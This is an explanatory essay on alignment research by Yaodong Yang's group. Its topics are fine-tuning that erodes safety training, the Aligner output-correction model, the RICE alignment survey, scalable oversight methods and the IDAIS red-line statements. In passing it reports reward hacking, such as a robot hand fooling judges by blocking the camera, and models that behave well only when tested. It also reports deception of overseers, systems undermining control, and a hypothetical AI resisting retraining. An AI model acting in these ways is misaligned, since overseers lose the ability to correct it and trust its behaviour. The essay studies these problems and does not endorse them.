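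Later work suggests that the return to pretraining is incomplete. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and then reversed the training until its behaviour score returned to its starting value. The probabilities the model gave to the first set of training data still depended on how much of that training it had received. Models that had received more of it also realigned faster. The researchers call the results compatible with elasticity, but conclude that a pull toward pretraining can't explain these lasting effects by itself.

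*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), with Yaodong Yang as corresponding author, compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training. The other trained on harmful examples first and then received the same safety training. Attacks almost never succeeded on either model, but the one with the harmful history became unsafe faster when both later received the same harmful training.

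Dangerous concepts were also more accessible in its internal states while it was refusing. The researchers translated these states into the 20 most likely words and counted those naming harmful goals or methods. The average difference was small, at most 0.106 words out of 20 for any model size. The difference in later behaviour is stronger evidence that two models can look equally safe without being equally robust.

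Several rival explanations do not assume a pull toward pretraining. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats training as movement through the space of a model's parameters, where some directions damage alignment. Training on an unrelated task may look safe because it starts at right angles to those directions, but its path curves as training continues and can turn toward them.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity and applies it to individual training examples. On this account, the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to make it revert. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested the related idea that the damage to alignment comes from examples whose training signal conflicts with safety. Training on harmless examples with little conflict did less damage than training on random ones, but attacks on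 the resulting models still succeeded more than 52 percent of the time.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity as one of several proposed causes of alignment's fragility. Alignment may also affect mainly the first few words of an answer, depend on a small share of the parameters, or break down when the new data resemble the alignment data. Several of these could be true at once. The fragility is well supported, at least in small open models, but the compression theory is only one possible explanation.

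### Aligner: correcting the answer instead of the model

If later training can undo alignment, the safeguard could instead go in a separate model. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small model that reads a question and a larger model's answer, then writes a corrected answer. It doesn't need access to the larger model's parameters, so the same Aligner can work with many models, including those available only through a company's interface.

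Aligner's training data contain about 50,000 examples built from 27,000 questions. Open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, wrote the original answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised them, leaving unchanged any that already met the standard. The group trained Aligner first to copy answers and then to correct them. It built versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on 11 models.

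The table shows some results for the 7-billion version. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. Fifty wins, thirty draws and twenty losses would give +30.

| Original model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +25.8 | +16.3 | +28.0 | −1.2 |
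| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +30.3 | +69.4 | +42.1 | +2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9 | +47.0 | +38.2 | +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +5.2 | +2.4 | −6.6 | +4.1 | +9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6 | +21.2 | +16.1 | +26.4 | +4.0 |

Aligner made every model's answers less harmful on both datasets, with the largest average gain for the poorly protected Alpaca-7B. Llama 2 70B Chat, which already had extensive safety training, gained little and became less helpful on HarmfulQA. The paper's abstract reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9 percent, but that figure matches the average for the tests of empathy and reasoning. The average for the two datasets in the table is 21.9 percent. GPT-4 helped write the corrections and judge the results, which may have favoured Aligner.

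A model can also correct itself. When the group asked GPT-4 to criticize and revise its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6 percent and harmlessness by 15.3 percent. Aligner, a separate corrector, improved helpfulness less (17.5 percent) but harmlessness more (26.9 percent).

Aligner takes little compute to train, because its size doesn't depend on the model it corrects. Ji and colleagues estimate that RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the training resources of the 7-billion Aligner. But every answer requires more computation with Aligner, since a second model has to read the finished text and write it out again. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a version that corrects one sentence at a time, so the larger model can continue from the corrected text and depends less on the corrector's ability.

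Neither version makes the larger model itself safe. Anyone who has its weights can run it without the corrector. Aligner is also a fine-tuned language model, so further training could presumably erode its own alignment. And a small model can't reliably correct errors about facts it doesn't know, which may be why truthfulness improved so little.

Developers can avoid the running cost by training the larger model on the corrected answers, but later training could then weaken that model's alignment. The results also depend on the training method. When Alpaca-7B learned to imitate the corrected answers, helpfulness rose by 14.0 percent and harmlessness by 63.7 percent. When the group used RLHF to train it to prefer the corrected answers to the originals, harmlessness rose by a similar amount but helpfulness fell by 38.9 percent.

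In *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to medicine. They trained a 2-billion-parameter corrector on 267,524 anonymized patient records. They report gains in helpfulness and harmlessness across eight models, but report no clinical trial.

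## The alignment survey, changing values and Yang's public positions

Later training can undo alignment, so developers can't do it just once. The group had already organized its survey around that idea. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines alignment in terms of human intentions and values. Yang is the corresponding author, and his co-authors come from Peking University and four universities in Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. The first version appeared in October 2023, and ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2026.

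The definition concerns what a system aims at more than how well it performs. An AI that tries to win at Go but loses to moderate opponents is still aligned, while one that plays skilfully toward some goal other than winning is misaligned.

### Four aims that can conflict

Ji and colleagues divide alignment into four aims, known as RICE. Robustness means the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack, for example when a user tries to trick it into answering a harmful request. Interpretability means people can understand its reasoning, including what happens inside the neural network. Controllability means people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down. Ethicality means it respects society's norms and values.

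Two of these aims, controllability and ethicality, conflict if a bank's managers order an AI system to reject loan applicants from one neighbourhood. The system could respect both by refusing the task but letting the managers shut it down. That stops working if the managers decide to retrain it to discriminate, because controllability also requires the system not to resist changes to its objective. It would then have to either accept retraining that will make it act unethically or resist and no longer be under human control.

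The survey doesn't rank the RICE aims, so RICE alone can't determine which should come first in this case. That depends on which mistake seems more likely or harder to repair. Someone who worries that training will instil the wrong values has reason to put control first, so that people can fix the error, while someone more worried about the people giving the orders has reason to want a system that can refuse them.

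RICE is broader than the common "helpful, honest and harmless" standard for assistants, which leaves out robustness and controllability. It also makes gaps in individual methods easier to see. In the survey's classification, RLHF mainly serves controllability and ethicality, helps somewhat with robustness, and has no direct role in interpretability.

### Forward and backward alignment

Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a cycle with two halves. Forward alignment is training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment is checking whether the system meets them in practice, governing its use, and revising the requirements for the next round of training.

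Forward alignment has to deal with two problems. The first is that feedback can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that human judges thought it had succeeded. The second is that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level, where they had always found the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it. The original training could not have separated reaching the end from getting the coin, because both earned the same reward.

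These problems roughly match what other researchers call outer and inner alignment. Ji and colleagues avoid those terms because people use them to mean different things. They admit the boundary between the problems can be vague. If a language model gives a detailed but harmful answer, it may have learned the wrong goal, or the annotators may have rewarded detail too generously.

Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance includes safety tests, deliberate attacks on the model and attempts to interpret its internal workings. Governance covers government rules, developers' own procedures and outside audits. Both continue throughout a system's life, including before training and after release. Safe RLHF's three rounds of attack and retraining were a small example of the cycle.

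The cycle works only if tests reveal the problems and the developer can still act on them. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass each round, which is one reason the survey includes interpretability alongside behavioural tests. A developer who has published a model's weights can train a better successor but can't recall the copies. The February 2024 version also included the question of how a model could stay safe after further fine-tuning, which the group later took up in its work on elasticity.

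### Supervising systems that people can't easily judge

RLHF depends on people being able to recognize a good answer. That becomes difficult when the answer is a large computer program or a summary of a book they haven't read. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on such tasks. Most of the methods in the survey rely on judging work being easier than doing it, and use AI to help people judge.

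Recursive reward modelling breaks the job of judging an AI's work into parts. To assess an AI's plan for a city, people might use a second AI to assess the traffic system, and further AIs to check road widths and public transport. People train each assistant with help from the assistants below it. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with several copies of an AI to do better than either could alone, then trains a new AI to imitate the team, and repeats the process with the new AI.

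Both methods can accumulate errors. If each stage independently had a 98 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 20 stages would be about 67 percent. The methods therefore need a way to catch and correct errors between stages.

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can expose its weakest point. Debate may fail if the judge can't follow the concepts, or if a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent about an earlier claim and show the judge any contradiction.

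Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning changes the AI's incentives instead. The person and the AI share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards, and the AI has to infer this from the person's behaviour. Suppose the AI estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, but letting the person veto the action if it is bad raises this to 6. The AI therefore gains by deferring, as long as it is uncertain and the person judges correctly. If it becomes confident in a mistaken view of what the person wants, the incentive to defer disappears.

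Weak-to-strong generalization is for tasks where judging is no easier than doing. The survey's section on it was a later addition, because it relies on a December 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. It was in place by the fourth version, in February 2024. Burns and colleagues trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success as

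share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Strong models often did better than their supervisors on language tasks and chess puzzles, but the gains were much smaller for reward modelling, the task closest to alignment training. A deeper difficulty, according to Ji and colleagues, is that researchers can calculate the recovered gap only when they know the correct answers. With a system that exceeded human ability, they would not have those answers to check whether it had generalized well or learned its supervisor's mistakes.

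The survey suggests combining the approaches, for example by letting weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. It also mentions the group's own Aligner as a possible component.

Such methods are already needed in 2026. That April, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in London, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces in full. According to the statement, frontier systems complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and they outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology. People can still supervise some of this work well, because they can test a program or have a computer check a proof. Advice on a long-term policy has no comparable check, and the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it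 is much weaker there.

### Whose values, and from which century

Even perfect supervision would not settle whose judgments an AI should follow. "Human values" could mean those of the user, the developer, a country or humanity as a whole, and all of these change. Ji and colleagues accept that universal values may not exist, but argue that some values recur across cultures. They cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys in 20 countries identified ten values that people recognized everywhere. They also warn that such findings may not hold in other periods and cultures. People who recognize the same values can also rank them differently, so two societies that both care about tradition and personal freedom can still disagree about divorce.

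Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't match all three majorities. Ji and colleagues look to social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, for better methods, though any method that picks a single winner in this example will override some majority.

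The group's *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the risk that AI systems trained on today's values will entrench today's moral mistakes. The researchers used texts from the 13th to the 21st century to produce 18 language models that stand in for people of different periods. An alignment method receives feedback from these models in historical order. In one task it has to keep up with their changing values, and in another to predict the next change. In a third, the AI both learns from the simulated people and influences them, so they may reinforce each other's errors.

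The project's main result is a working testbed with two kinds of baseline method. One keeps updating on the latest feedback, while the other extends past trends into the future. The strongest objection is that values can change without improving, so a method that perfectly predicted the next century's values could still adopt cruel ones. The texts are also an incomplete record of past values, because they overrepresent people who could write and whose work survived.

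Zhang and colleagues address differences between cultures in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026. They use the World Values Survey, an international series of opinion surveys, to build AI agents that represent different regions. The agents negotiate a shared position by proposing arguments and adjusting how much weight they give to each. To look for a Nash equilibrium, the method starts with a few strategies, finds an equilibrium among them, adds each agent's best response to that equilibrium, and repeats. This procedure comes directly from the research on games that Yang did before he turned to language models.

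Zhang and colleagues report that their method produces better consensus and more balanced compromises than the methods they compared it with. One of their measures of acceptance is the probability an agent assigns to the agreed text. This is a questionable substitute for consent, since a model may assign a high probability to a vague statement that the people it represents would reject. An equilibrium may also be unfair, because a side with little to gain from any deal on offer may settle for a bad one. The method could help people find compromises, but it can't show that they have agreed to them.

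### Alignment research in China

Yang's group has also helped make alignment research accessible to Chinese readers. The survey has a website with tutorials and collections of papers for beginners. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), with Yang again as corresponding author, then presented RICE and the alignment cycle in Chinese. It opens with the risks of failed alignment and cites the 2023 statement by AI experts and public figures that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because it is a joint text, it is better evidence of how the group introduces the subject than of how likely Yang himself thinks extinction is.

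The group's researchers have also worked on commercial models. Jiaming Ji, Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan and Borong Zhang, who co-wrote the alignment survey, also co-wrote the 2023 technical report on Baichuan 2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Baichuan. This work and Yang's position at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence connect the group to the development of Chinese models, but they don't establish how much the group changed those models.

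### The statements Yang signed

*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page about the meetings, lists Yang as a signatory of the Beijing statement of March 2024 and the Venice statement of September 2024. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao also signed both. Yang endorsed the joint texts by signing them, but he did not necessarily write them and might word some points differently.

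IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposes five limits.

| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Weapons assistance | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
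| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines |

The last line protects the other four, because tests for them are of little use if a system can hide its abilities. The group published a general survey of AI deception in 2025. The Beijing signatories also call on governments to register large training runs and powerful models, and to make access to global markets depend on meeting common safety standards. They ask AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

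A red line has the same form as the limits in the group's research, but the statement requires stronger evidence than Safe RLHF can provide. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will stay within the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Safe RLHF limits average harm, so a model could stay within that limit and still occasionally help someone design a weapon. Regulators would also have to turn words such as "unduly" and "substantially" into measurable thresholds before they could enforce the lines. The signatories recognize this and ask for methods of doing so before the risk becomes serious.

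IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, deals more with institutions. A public good benefits even those who don't pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The signatories therefore want states to cooperate on safety even while they compete on AI capabilities. They propose an international body to coordinate emergency plans, and funds for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and states claim. The funding target, "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, is looser than the one set in Beijing.

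The Venice statement also gives a more definite procedure for enforcing the red lines. Developers would test models for early signs of approaching a red line. For models above a set level of capability, they would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. Most of this procedure is what the survey calls backward alignment.

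A copy of the organizers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, doesn't list Yang among the signatories of the Shanghai statement of July 2025. His absence from the list isn't evidence of his views. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders of the dialogues among the London signatories and mentions many others without naming them.

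The two later statements describe systems much closer to the lines that Yang and the others drew in Beijing. The Shanghai signatories warn that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The London signatories predict that within a year, people with minimal resources will have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They also describe the safeguards in current models, especially open-weight ones, as fragile and routinely bypassed, which is consistent with what the PKU-Alignment group found when it fine-tuned small open models. For open models, they recommend removing the most dangerous biological material from the pretraining data. If pretraining has the lasting influence that the elasticity theory predicts, it is a better place to intervene than alignment training, though the signatories don't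 consider removing the data a durable solution on its own.
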